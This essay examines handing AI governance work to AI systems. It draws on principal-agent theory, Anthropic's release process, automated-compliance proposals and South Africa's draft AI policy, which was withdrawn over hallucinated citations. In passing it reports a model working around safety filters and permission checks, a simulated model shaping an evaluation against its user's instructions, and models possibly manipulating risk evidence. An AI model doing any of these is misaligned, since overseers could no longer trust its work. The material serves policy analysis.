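# Using AI systems to help govern AI: how delegation can go wrong and what safeguards it needs

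## What it means to hand AI governance work to AI systems

AI governance is the work of making, applying and checking rules for artificial intelligence. The governance bodies that do this work include legislatures, agencies, government test institutes, independent auditors and the risk teams inside AI companies. These bodies increasingly use AI themselves. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, supposes that everyone in the field, including people at the leading AI companies, already relies on chatbots at least for research and editing. Delegation means letting an AI system do any part of governance work, from gathering background reading to making the decision.

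The systems in question are mostly language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to follow instructions. These models can summarise a statute, write software or grade an essay, and some now work as agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists what an agent adds to a language model: the user sets a goal and the system picks the means, it can call on tools and other AI systems, and it acts directly on the outside world, for instance by making a payment.

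### One decision, step by step

One question in AI governance is which test results should stop a company from releasing a new model. Developers call these tests evaluations and use them to measure what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published much of its procedure, so readers can see where an AI system could do some of the work.

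The first step in governing AI is to decide which dangers matter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, sets one threshold at models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. An AI system could survey the literature on such weapons and propose wording for the threshold. The next step is to choose tests and cutoff scores. The company treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and risks.) An AI system could write the test tasks and suggest the cutoff.

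AI systems already do a good deal of the work of running and grading the tests. The card describes an automated audit of the model's behaviour and a test of online influence campaigns in which Claude models stood in for the human targets. Anthropic went further with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and used it to debug the software that was testing it. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* examines that case.

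The scores are not enough to settle the matter. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the virology tasks, above the mark on both. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, where human experts average 0.221. But when asked to design DNA fragments that get past the screening of gene-synthesis firms, it met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten. Somebody has to weigh these results along with the ratings of specialists who tried the model. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the line described above but falls short of a higher one, and released it with filters on risky topics for the general public and looser ones for vetted users. In April 2026, by contrast, the company had kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release after a jump in capabilities, as that model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) explains. Weighing such evidence requires analysis and writing, and a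 language model can do both.

Review and approval come last. Anthropic publishes risk reports, its broader assessments, every three to six months. In-house experts write the draft and colleagues criticise it, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and inform the board and a separate oversight trust. A model has already taken part in the review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an instance of Claude Mythos 5, with access to internal messages, documents and code, spent 24 minutes checking a draft and returned three criticisms, which the company published and called fair. Two people still make the decision, though no technical obstacle keeps a company from handing that to a model too.

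### The tasks and who does them

The release decision combines several kinds of work that elsewhere fall to different bodies.

| Task | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writing bills, agency rules, guidance and company policies | Legislators and their staff, agencies, standards bodies, company policy teams |
| Threshold setting | Fixing the level of ability or risk at which a duty begins | Legislatures and agencies in law; AI companies in their own frameworks |
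| Evaluation | Testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour | Mostly developers; also government institutes and independent evaluators |
| Monitoring | Watching models in use and checking that companies keep to the rules | Developers' safety teams, agencies, auditors |
| Enforcement | Investigating breaches and imposing penalties or corrections | Agencies and courts; compliance officers inside companies |
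| Negotiation | Settling terms between governments, or between regulators and companies | Diplomats, agency officials, company lawyers |

Companies do a large share of this work on themselves. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. It also sets its own thresholds and often revises them. Anthropic (2026) published four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and a fifth followed in July. The May version changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that can "significantly help" dangerous actors, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. By the company's own assessment, its models may meet the old threshold but do not yet meet the new one.

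Outsiders check some of the work. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk through automating AI research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Governments also test models, and NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidance on the ways AI agents cheat in evaluations.

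Some of these tasks have results that are easier to verify than others. An evaluator with access to the model can rerun a test and compare the scores. Rerunning a test cannot confirm that a risk threshold is right, because setting one requires a judgement about how much risk the public should bear.

### Five degrees of delegation

*Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq, 2022) describes a continuum of AI use in regulation. At one end, an agency uses AI occasionally, for example to check whether its enforcement priorities have shifted over a decade. At the other, a statute contains a learning algorithm whose output is the legal standard. For AI governance, it helps to distinguish five points on this continuum, illustrated here with the release decision.

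1. **Research help.** The system finds and summarises material, such as studies of how far chatbots help novices in a laboratory. A person does the analysis.
2. **Drafting.** The system writes the risk assessment, and a person edits it.
3. **Recommending.** The system proposes an answer with reasons, for example to delay the release until a filter improves. A person decides, with the proposal as one input among others.
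4. **Deciding with human sign-off.** The system settles the matter, and its decision takes effect once a person approves.
5. **Deciding alone.** The decision takes effect without approval, though people may look at it afterwards.

Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the system. Under this distinction, even a system that makes decisions alone does not choose its own goal. The separation protects less than it seems to in governance, because much of the work is deciding what the goal means. An instruction to keep catastrophic risk low leaves open which risks count, how low they must be, and what evidence would be enough.

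The formal degree of delegation can also mislead. Where an AI system only analyses and a person decides, Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that the person will at some point stop exercising independent judgement and just approve the output. This would reflect what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If a system gets five decisions in a hundred wrong and the responsible official approves all hundred, a person has formally decided each case, but the decisions are the same as if the system had acted alone, only later. How often the person changes the output, and whether those changes correct the system's errors, is a better guide to the actual degree of delegation than the person's job description.

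Research help can also settle an outcome if the system controls what people see. According to The Next Web, when Anthropic discovered that its biological-weapons filters had been off for some contractors, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the record of about 133 million exchanges, and staff then read 92 transcripts. The model almost entirely determined which conversations people would read, though it made no decision about anyone. Staff could not have read every exchange, and the realistic alternative was a small random sample.

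Human judgement still plays a part at the far end of the scale. Cuéllar and Huq point out that people choose the goals, the relevant data and the balance between competing values when they design the system. They make those choices before any particular case arises, and the people affected may never learn who made them.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists and political scientists have long studied the difficulty of delegating work to someone who knows more than you do, which they call the principal-agent problem. The principal delegates the work and the agent does it. For example, a legislature that wants safe workplaces cannot study every chemical in every factory, so it creates an agency with the power to write detailed rules. The agency soon knows far more about the subject than the legislature does, which is called information asymmetry. The agency may also come to want different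 things from the legislature, which is called preference divergence. Its staff may grow close to the industry or prefer to avoid conflict.

A legislature has trouble controlling an agency that both knows more than it does and has different goals, because it cannot tell the agency's sound technical judgements from its self-serving ones. Either condition alone is manageable. The legislature can leave an expert agency to work if they share the same goals, and it can correct an agency with different goals if it understands everything the agency does.

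A simple model makes the trade-off precise. Suppose the legislature wants an outcome of 0 on some scale and the agency wants an outcome of *b*. The actual outcome is the rule plus a surprise that depends on the facts of the industry and has mean zero and variance σ². The agency sees the surprise before it writes the rule, but the legislature does not. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 0. If the legislature writes the rule itself, its average loss is σ². If it delegates, the agency offsets the surprise and brings the outcome to *b*, so the loss is *b*². Delegation is better for the legislature whenever *b*² is smaller than σ², so a legislature that knows little about the industry should accept an agency whose goal differs somewhat from its own.

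The same reasoning favours delegating to a capable AI system, provided that someone can estimate *b*. In an AI system, preference divergence is called misalignment, which means that the system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Anthropic's alignment researchers have simulated this with models from six developers. In one example, a model shapes an evaluation against its user's instructions. The behaviour observed in actual use is milder. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it examined, each time to finish the user's task rather than for a purpose of its own. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figure includes only the cases that the monitoring detected. Legislators can look at who runs a human agency, whom it hires and where its officials go afterwards, but for a model they depend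 largely on evaluations, and evaluation is one of the tasks that governance bodies are tempted to delegate.

### From a cure for wayward agencies to a new kind of agent

In 2022, Cuéllar and Huq saw AI partly as a remedy for the principal-agent problem. Their examples, which came from outside AI governance, were a machine-learning tool that defines what a bank must do against money laundering and a pollution standard that adjusts as factories change their behaviour. A legislature that wrote its judgement into such a tool would leave its agencies less room to depart from it. But Cuéllar and Huq also recognised that legislators cannot build the tool themselves, so they must trust the engineers who do and the sources of the training data, which revives the old worry about capture.

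By 2025, language models could do the research, analysis and writing that make up rulemaking. Caputo gives the AI system the agency's role, that of an expert that may know more than its overseers and may pursue different goals. Caputo looks to administrative law, the law that controls agencies, for ways to manage this.

The comparison with an agency is useful but incomplete, partly because with AI the regulated product is also the regulator's tool. A language model can help draft a law on AI, whereas the telegraph, which governments also adopted when it was new, could not help draft a law on telegraphs. If models in general tend to overlook some danger, a model assigned to look for it may well miss it too.

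An agency that uses a commercial model to draft rules for AI developers buys its drafting help from a company that those rules will bind. This matters even if the company intends no harm, because it chooses the training data, decides which requests the model refuses, and can change the model between drafts.

The system can also help design the institutions that will govern it and its successors. Caputo expects that, if models keep improving, AI will probably one day design better institutions than people do, but still considers it dangerous to simply hand the decisions over to AI. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI can automate research, AI systems might also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. The company recommends that developers then examine carefully whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

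### What can go wrong

A model can hallucinate, presenting a false statement or an invented source as fact, and the error can pass from a draft into an official rule and then into other documents. An AI evaluator, a model that tests or grades another model, may share that model's blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about evaluators from the same model family. A system may give reasons for a decision that nobody can check against what actually produced it. A supplier, an official or an organised interest may steer the system so that the regulator serves them instead of the public. When a delegated decision does damage, there may be no one who can properly answer for it, and the officials who used to do the work may have lost the skill to take it over again.

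Keeping AI out of governance work can also do harm. Caputo argues that regulators will need AI tools to keep up with the risks of advanced AI, and rules that come too late don't protect people from those risks.

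## The case for using AI to govern AI

The argument for delegation is that AI development is speeding up, while the bodies that govern it have too few people and too little expertise to keep pace. AI systems can do part of the work, so a governance body that refuses to use them governs AI less well than it could. The argument also assumes that officials would use the extra capacity well.

### How much AI research AI now does

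Most of the evidence that AI development is speeding up comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of its research and development its Claude models do. It estimated that Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the details. Claude had led less than 1% of the work in February. By Anthropic's definition, a system leads a task when it does most of it from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it entirely on its own.

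To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Because AI models estimated AI's own contribution, the exact share is less reliable than the direction of the change, but grading errors would have to be very large to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%.

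In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), has newer estimates of how often OpenAI's agents succeed, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises. In October, agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help from a human, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

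None of these figures measures how fast AI itself improves. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its metrics because research has many bottlenecks, and it adds that people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

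METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside check, based on unusually deep access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to combine it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) found that, in public models, the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The speed-up is therefore real, but its size is uncertain, and regulators have to plan for it without a reliable way to measure it.

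### What governance bodies lack

The evidence on staffing is less direct. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, observes that the US federal government has been cutting its expert workforce while its agencies report 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". As an example of slow procedure, Caputo notes that the government took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble to change one number in the air pollution standard for fine particles. These facts describe federal agencies in general, and a small AI testing institute may be better or worse off. The cuts were also a political choice. A government short of experts could hire some, so a shortage alone doesn't show that AI is the only remedy.

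Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that hiring human assessors would not be enough. A modern AI system may contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and its developers change it constantly, so the version that assessors check may be out of date by the time they finish. Marino and Lane instead propose two programs. An "Inspector" tests whether the system meets the law and sends any fault to a "Mechanic", which repairs it and calls the Inspector again. The proposal is a blueprint, and they concede that verifying information from untrusted suppliers is still an open problem. Their argument about speed applies well to checks that must be repeated after every update, but less well to judgements such as where to set a risk threshold, which a legislature can take months to make.

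Governance bodies lack access to some evidence, and no AI tool would let them analyse evidence they do not have. For example, governments and the public saw only the redacted version of METR's assessment.

### Brundage's three reasons

*Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*, by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, is the best-known short defence of the claim that AI can do part of the work of governing AI. Brundage argues only that AI can help by "more than zero", and he names conditions that each of his reasons depends on.

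Companies already use AI models to detect misuse, point out flaws in another model's reasoning and supply feedback during training. OpenAI's security staff used ChatGPT to translate, sort and summarise messages from accounts that were running disinformation campaigns. These early examples come from Brundage, and the practice has since grown much larger. According to 凤凰网, one Anthropic monitor checks the actions of AI agents before they take effect. It covered more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer.

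Extending this argument to governance in general assumes that safety and security are typical of it. Brundage sees nothing obviously special about them, but security, at least, is different because a team that receives a report of a software flaw can try to reproduce the flaw and so learn whether the model was right. There is no such test for whether a risk threshold is correct. The success of monitoring is therefore good evidence for delegating other work with checkable results, but weak evidence for delegating the rest.

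Brundage also argues that a company that can afford to train a new model can afford to run huge numbers of copies of its older models to examine the new one for signs of danger, because training a model costs far more than running it once. In a hypothetical case where training costs $1 billion and an older model can examine one of the new model's answers for one cent, 1% of the training budget would pay for a billion examinations. The company could also let the older model reason for much longer about each answer, or train it specially to detect deception, which might give it an advantage over a newer model that is better at most other things.

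For this to work, Brundage stresses, a sizeable fraction of the world's computing power would have to go to such checks, and how to bring this about is unsolved. The checks would also be expensive for a public body. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. The older models must also be able to recognise the danger, and a billion copies of one model may all miss the same thing.

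A similar proposal, *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, would use restricted AI systems to monitor both people and more advanced AI. The restricted systems would have no power to act themselves. The proposal raises the prospect of organisations that resist corruption with 99.99% reliability, but it does not test such a system, so the figure is best read as an aspiration.

The remaining reason is that AI could help people make better decisions. Brundage imagines a mediator that receives confidential information from two governments and suggests the best compromise under criteria both have accepted, an adviser that helps a committee avoid groupthink, and simulations that expose a bad assumption before anyone acts on it. A mediator is useful only if each side is extremely sure that it works as advertised and won't leak information. Advice helps only people who want to decide well.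 Brundage calls all of these uses speculative and says nobody treats them as urgent.

Analysis alone also cannot remove every danger. Brundage notes that if AI makes biological weapons easier to build, people will need physical defences such as ventilation, and that better vaccine design will not help if nobody can distribute the vaccine in time.

### Automated compliance

AI can work for regulated companies as well as for their overseers, and this changes the economics of regulation. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that AI systems will do much of the work of complying with regulation. Their joint proposal is more interesting because they disagree about how much regulation AI needs.

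Marino and Lane cite an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to lower compliance costs for work that happens on a computer and doesn't inherently require a human.

| Costs AI could reduce | Costs that would largely remain |
|---|---|
| Testing a model on standard safety questions | Physically guarding a data centre |
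| Automated red-teaming, in which one model attacks another to find its flaws | Red-teaming by people, where the rules call for it |
| Writing transparency reports and corresponding with regulators | Waiting out a fixed period, such as six months before releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) |
| Turning a new legal duty into an internal procedure | Profits lost because staff and money went to compliance |

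If compliance is expensive now but will be cheap later, regulating early may burden small companies and slow useful research, while regulating late may leave people exposed. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an *automatability trigger*, under which the legislature passes the rule now but the rule takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work below a set cost.

One illustration is a ban on unauthorised exports of the weights of models that would substantially help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The ban would begin one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated tool can identify the models the ban covers. The tool must wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models and miss at most 1% of dangerous ones. It must also cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every firm on fair terms and produce a summary that a person can review.

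The following prices are invented to show how such a trigger would work. Suppose human experts charge $400,000 to test one model, and an accurate automated tool appears in January 2027 and halves in price every six months.

| Date | Price per model (invented) | Status of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | $160,000 | Waiting |
| July 2027 | $80,000 | Waiting |
| January 2028 | $40,000 | Waiting |
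| July 2028 | $20,000 | Waiting |
| January 2029 | $10,000 | Secretary certifies the tool; rule begins in February |

A start-up that releases four models a year then pays $40,000 a year for testing instead of $1.6 million. But if the first model able to help a novice make a pathogen appears in January 2028, the law does not restrict its export for thirteen months. With a ceiling of $40,000, the rule would take effect in February 2028, one month after the model appears. By choosing the ceiling, the legislature decides how much companies should pay for earlier protection.

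O'Keefe and Frazier accept that a trigger can fire too late. In the shorter Lawfare version, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, they argue that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. That argument would not cover a specialised model, such as one trained on biological sequences, that could be dangerous without being able to write a report. They also admit that nothing in their draft forces the Secretary to make the determination, so an administration hostile to the rule could stall it for years.

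Suppose 10 models out of 1,000 are dangerous, and a tool misses 1% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. It will catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 10 safe models, so about half of its alarms will be false. Human reviewers can deal with those false alarms, but proving that the tool is accurate enough is harder. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an official would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and find that it missed none. It is unclear where the official would get that many.

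Even so, the trigger has a political advantage over a fixed starting date. Supporters of regulation agree to wait, and opponents commit to accepting it once AI has advanced, without either side having to guess when that will be.

O'Keefe and Frazier want regulators to automate as well. They say many agencies receive inaccurate or outdated information from companies and lack the means to pursue those at fault. If only companies automate, they can produce reports faster than officials can read them, and the agency falls further behind. If both sides use AI, an agency could draft many versions of a rule, receive a detailed response to each from the companies' systems, and compare the versions before choosing one. A company could ask an AI system how a rule applies and get an answer almost immediately. The system would keep the company's business secrets from human officials unless a dispute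 arose. O'Keefe and Frazier would still reserve many governance tasks for humans.

### Could compliance cost almost nothing?

The law professor Paul Ohm goes further in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025). He predicts that AI will bring the cost of compliance so close to zero that we should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. Ohm goes through the duties in the EU AI Act, such as documenting a system's design, assessing its training data and writing instructions for users, and concludes that current models can do each of them at least in part. In one practical example, a court in Hamburg had to decide whether website owners' ban on copying their images was "machine-readable". The ban was written in ordinary prose in their terms of service, and the court held that this counted because language models can now read prose.

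Ohm agrees with O'Keefe and Frazier that AI will lower compliance costs, but they disagree about what a legislature should do in the meantime. Ohm thinks compliance cost is already an outdated objection to new rules. O'Keefe and Frazier answer that costs have not yet reached zero, so a forecast is little help in deciding whether to regulate today, and they expect more of the cost to remain than Ohm does. The disagreement depends largely on how compliance cost is defined. Ohm counts paperwork and due diligence but leaves out changes to the product or to the company's behaviour. A rule that makes a developer hold back a model for six months might therefore have almost no compliance cost in Ohm's sense and still be very expensive. Ohm also grants that AI cannot fully automate review by a company's board or consultation with the public.

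Some people think AI is too unreliable for this work. Ohm replies that if AI cannot manage even routine compliance, there is all the more reason to regulate it. That may be right, but regulation would then be both necessary and costly, and Ohm says we are leaving that situation behind.

### Whether more capacity changes what officials do

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) disputes the assumption that officials would use the extra capacity well. He argues that AI improves what an agency can produce without changing what its officials are trying to achieve. If they settle a question for political reasons before consulting the public, better tools will give them a more polished justification for the same decision. Broughel writes about US agencies in general, but the point also applies to AI regulators and to companies' own risk teams.

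This fits the model of delegation introduced earlier, in which *b* is the gap between the agency's goal and the legislature's. Suppose the agency's analysis leaves an error with variance *s*². The legislature's average loss from delegating is then *b*² + *s*². Better tools reduce *s*² but don't change *b*. If *b* is 3 and *s*² is 4, the loss is 13, and even perfect analysis would only reduce it to 9.

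A hypothetical case on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, shows how hard this could be to detect. The US housing department uses AI to draft a proposal to revoke a regulation, analyse the public's comments and write the final notice with its replies. The process might look more responsive than usual to the public, since the department could answer more comments individually, whether or not any comment had changed the rule. Broughel also expects AI to make comments so easy to write that the public's input becomes less informative. Yet Broughel cites evidence that consultation can matter. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed 52 program offices, almost all said comments had led to some substantive change in their final rules.

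In a reply published with Broughel's essay, Caputo concedes that agencies might use AI for show and that legal reform is probably necessary, but argues that Congress, courts and the public could use advanced AI to oversee agencies directly. Caputo had already described how overseers could use it to question a huge record at little cost, and to find and test the assumptions on which a decision depends. Today they often just confirm that the paperwork exists.

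In the model, this answers the objection, because giving AI to the overseer can change an agency's behaviour even though giving it to the agency cannot. If the legislature's own uncertainty about the facts, σ², starts at 20, it delegates, because its loss is 13 if it delegates and 20 if it writes the rule itself. If the agency then gets perfect analysis and AI cuts the legislature's uncertainty to 6, the legislature would rather write the rule itself, at a loss of 6, than delegate at a loss of 9. An agency that wants to keep the job has to bring *b* below about 2.4.

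But legislators have incentives too, and making oversight easier does not make them want to do it. Caputo's reply is most convincing for people who already want to oversee agencies but lack the means, such as journalists, advocacy groups and companies that a rule treats unfairly. They would also need the agency's records, and Caputo leaves open whether anyone will use AI this way.

### The cost of not delegating

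Without AI, human reading would provide almost no oversight of rare events in very large records, as figures from Anthropic's monitoring illustrate. A model flags 100,000 transcripts every week, and if a person needed five minutes to read each one, the company would need more than 200 full-time readers. Without the model, people would have to read a random sample. The other monitor blocks one in 47,000 actions, so someone who checked 1,000 random actions would have about a 2% chance of seeing even one of the kind it blocks. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the monitors miss.

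Refusing to use AI does much less harm in other tasks. A legislature that has people set a risk threshold loses some time and perhaps some thoroughness. It can also choose rules that need little checking. For example, AI cannot help companies shorten a mandatory waiting period, and a regulator can verify compliance with a calendar. Slowing AI development would also ease the pressure to delegate, and Anthropic notes that its chief executive has called for developers to coordinate a slowdown. The claim that refusing to use AI leaves it less well governed holds where there is too much work for people to do and no simpler rule would suffice.

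Caution has drawbacks even after a government decides to use AI. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock warns that bad actors may outmaneuver a government that adopts AI too slowly, while one that adopts it too fast invites surveillance and other abuses. Safeguards can also become an obstacle. The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, describes how putting in place and verifying all 300 security controls associated with one law can add months or even years to a federal software project. This work takes time away from testing, and the software ends up less secure.

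## How a model's mistakes get into official rules

A false statement from a language model does no harm until somebody relies on it. It can become part of a rule only if the official who asked for the text, the colleagues who review it and the people who approve it all miss the error. In April 2026, everyone in the South African government who handled the country's draft national policy on AI missed the invented sources in it.

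### South Africa's draft policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies had been working on the policy since 2024. The cabinet approved a draft on 25 March 2026 and the department published it on 10 April, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news agency. The public had until 10 June to comment. The draft would have created a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an AI Regulatory Authority, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). It would also have set up an insurance fund for people harmed by AI.

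Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* recounts that an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems with the draft. The next day, News24 published *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), for which journalists had gone through all 67 entries in the reference list. They found no evidence that the "AI Policy Journal" cited in one entry exists. Other entries gave volume and page numbers in real journals, but editors at two of those journals confirmed that they had never published the articles, and the editor of a third could not find the one attributed to it.

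The department first called these "minor referencing discrepancies" and said they did not affect the substance of the policy. The minister, Malatsi, withdrew the policy on 26 April. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and that the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

Reports differ on how many of the 67 references were fake. News24 counted at least six (9%) but could not establish the exact number. *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a bulletin by the law firm DLA Piper, puts the share at "at least 10%", which would mean at least seven, but identifies none of them. News24 is the better source because its journalists checked the list and printed examples.

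The department suspended two officials during its investigation. Malatsi appointed seven unpaid experts to review the draft, and The Citizen reports that their job includes checking that every reference is genuine. The department's staff will still do the writing. The cabinet approved the withdrawal on 5 June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and ITWeb (2026) reports that a notice in the Government Gazette of 12 June made it formal.

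In May the department planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. By late October the draft was instead due to go to the cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). In November the officials responsible told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief it on the new version (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*).

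No false claim became law, and the department had always described the draft as a work in progress. The main effect has been a delay of about a year. South Africa still has some guidance in the meantime, because the policy framework the department issued in August 2024 still stands. In *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, the law firm Fasken expects the next draft to follow much the same direction.

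### How the references got through

The error probably began with a model's output. When someone asks a language model for sources, it can combine plausible authors, a plausible title and a real journal into an article that nobody wrote. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, notes that how convincing such text sounds is only loosely related to its accuracy. Ascher suggests asking a model the same question more than once, since chance affects the answer and an invented detail may change. Searching a library catalogue is more reliable. A second model can also help, though it may make the same mistake. The historian Johan Fourie, who assisted News24, could not find three of the references, and neither could an AI tool he then asked. The department therefore had access to tools that could catch this error, probably for free.

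The person who prompted the model is best placed to catch a mistake at the drafting stage, because they know which passages to distrust. The two suspended officials later acknowledged, according to Moonstone, that ChatGPT had been used in editing the policy, but nobody had told the reviewers. Reviewers usually can't tell from the text itself. In the summer of 2026, however, an aide to the US congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the public record included the time stamp and the words "Claude responded:" (Washington Post, 2026). Without that line, readers would have had no reason to suspect that the text came from a chatbot.

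It is still unclear where the fake South African references came from. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told Parliament that they came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background, but would not confirm this when the committee's chairperson asked. Of the five invented titles that News24 printed, four name South Africa and the fifth names Africa, so they are unlikely to have come from a Chilean document unless a person or a model rewrote them.

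Internal review should have caught the error. Malatsi said the department did not examine the reference list, an explanation that gave Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) its headline. Reviewers mostly want to know whether they agree with a policy, and each can assume that somebody else has checked the sources. Members of Parliament doubted that two officials could be solely responsible for a document that had passed through so many stages, and Malatsi accepted that the system had failed as well. Asked whether the government had the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field, the minister answered, "The truth of the matter is we don't." That lack of capability makes AI drafting attractive and leaves fewer people who would notice that a famous-sounding article does not exist.

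Another South African department had a similar problem. A revised white paper from the Department of Home Affairs reportedly contained fictitious references. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, links to this case from its entry on the AI policy, *Incident 1467*. The two departments suspended four officials in total.

Publication exposed the mistake in 15 days, which is a good argument for public consultation. But it worked because the document had a reference list that an outsider could check from a desk and a subject that journalists cared about. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments, a procedure called notice and comment. A company that sets a risk threshold for its own models has no such duty, and neither does an agency that writes an internal manual for its inspectors, so a sceptical reader might never see an invented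 source in either case.

If nobody notices an error at publication, it can spread to later documents. Under the original timetable, which DLA Piper describes, South Africa would have issued guidelines and requirements for high-risk uses of AI in the year after it adopted the policy. The officials who wrote those would naturally have cited the policy rather than the articles behind it. A false claim would then have had a real official source, and anyone who checked the citation would have found the claim there. Withdrawing the draft prevents this only if people know it was withdrawn. Copies remain online, and a researcher or a language model may still pick up the invented articles from them.

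### What a spot check would have found

Checking only a sample of the references saves time but can miss the fake ones. If exactly six of the 67 were fake and a reviewer had picked ten at random, the chance that the first was genuine would be 61/67. Given that, the chance that the second was genuine would be 60/66, and so on down to 52/58 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about a 36% chance that the reviewer would have found nothing wrong.

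| References checked | Chance of missing all six fakes | Chance of missing a single fake, if there were only one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 85% |
| 20 | 11% | 70% |
| 26 | 5% | 61% |
| 67 | 0% | 0% |

A spot check can show whether many of the references in a list are bad, but it can't reliably confirm that all of them are sound, which a government needs to know before it publishes. The department had spent about two years on the policy, and at five minutes per reference, one person could have checked all 67 in less than six hours.

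These figures also assume that a reviewer who looks up a fake will recognise it. That is a fair assumption for an article that does not exist, but much less so for other kinds of error.

### Errors with nothing to look up

Suppose a model drafts a bill requiring developers to test each new AI model for its ability to help make biological weapons "before public release". The bill doesn't mention models that a company uses only internally. Every source in the accompanying memo is real and every sentence is true. A reviewer could check any number of sentences at random and find no errors, because the problem is a missing clause. To notice it, someone has to think of a dangerous model that is never released to the public and ask whether the bill covers it.

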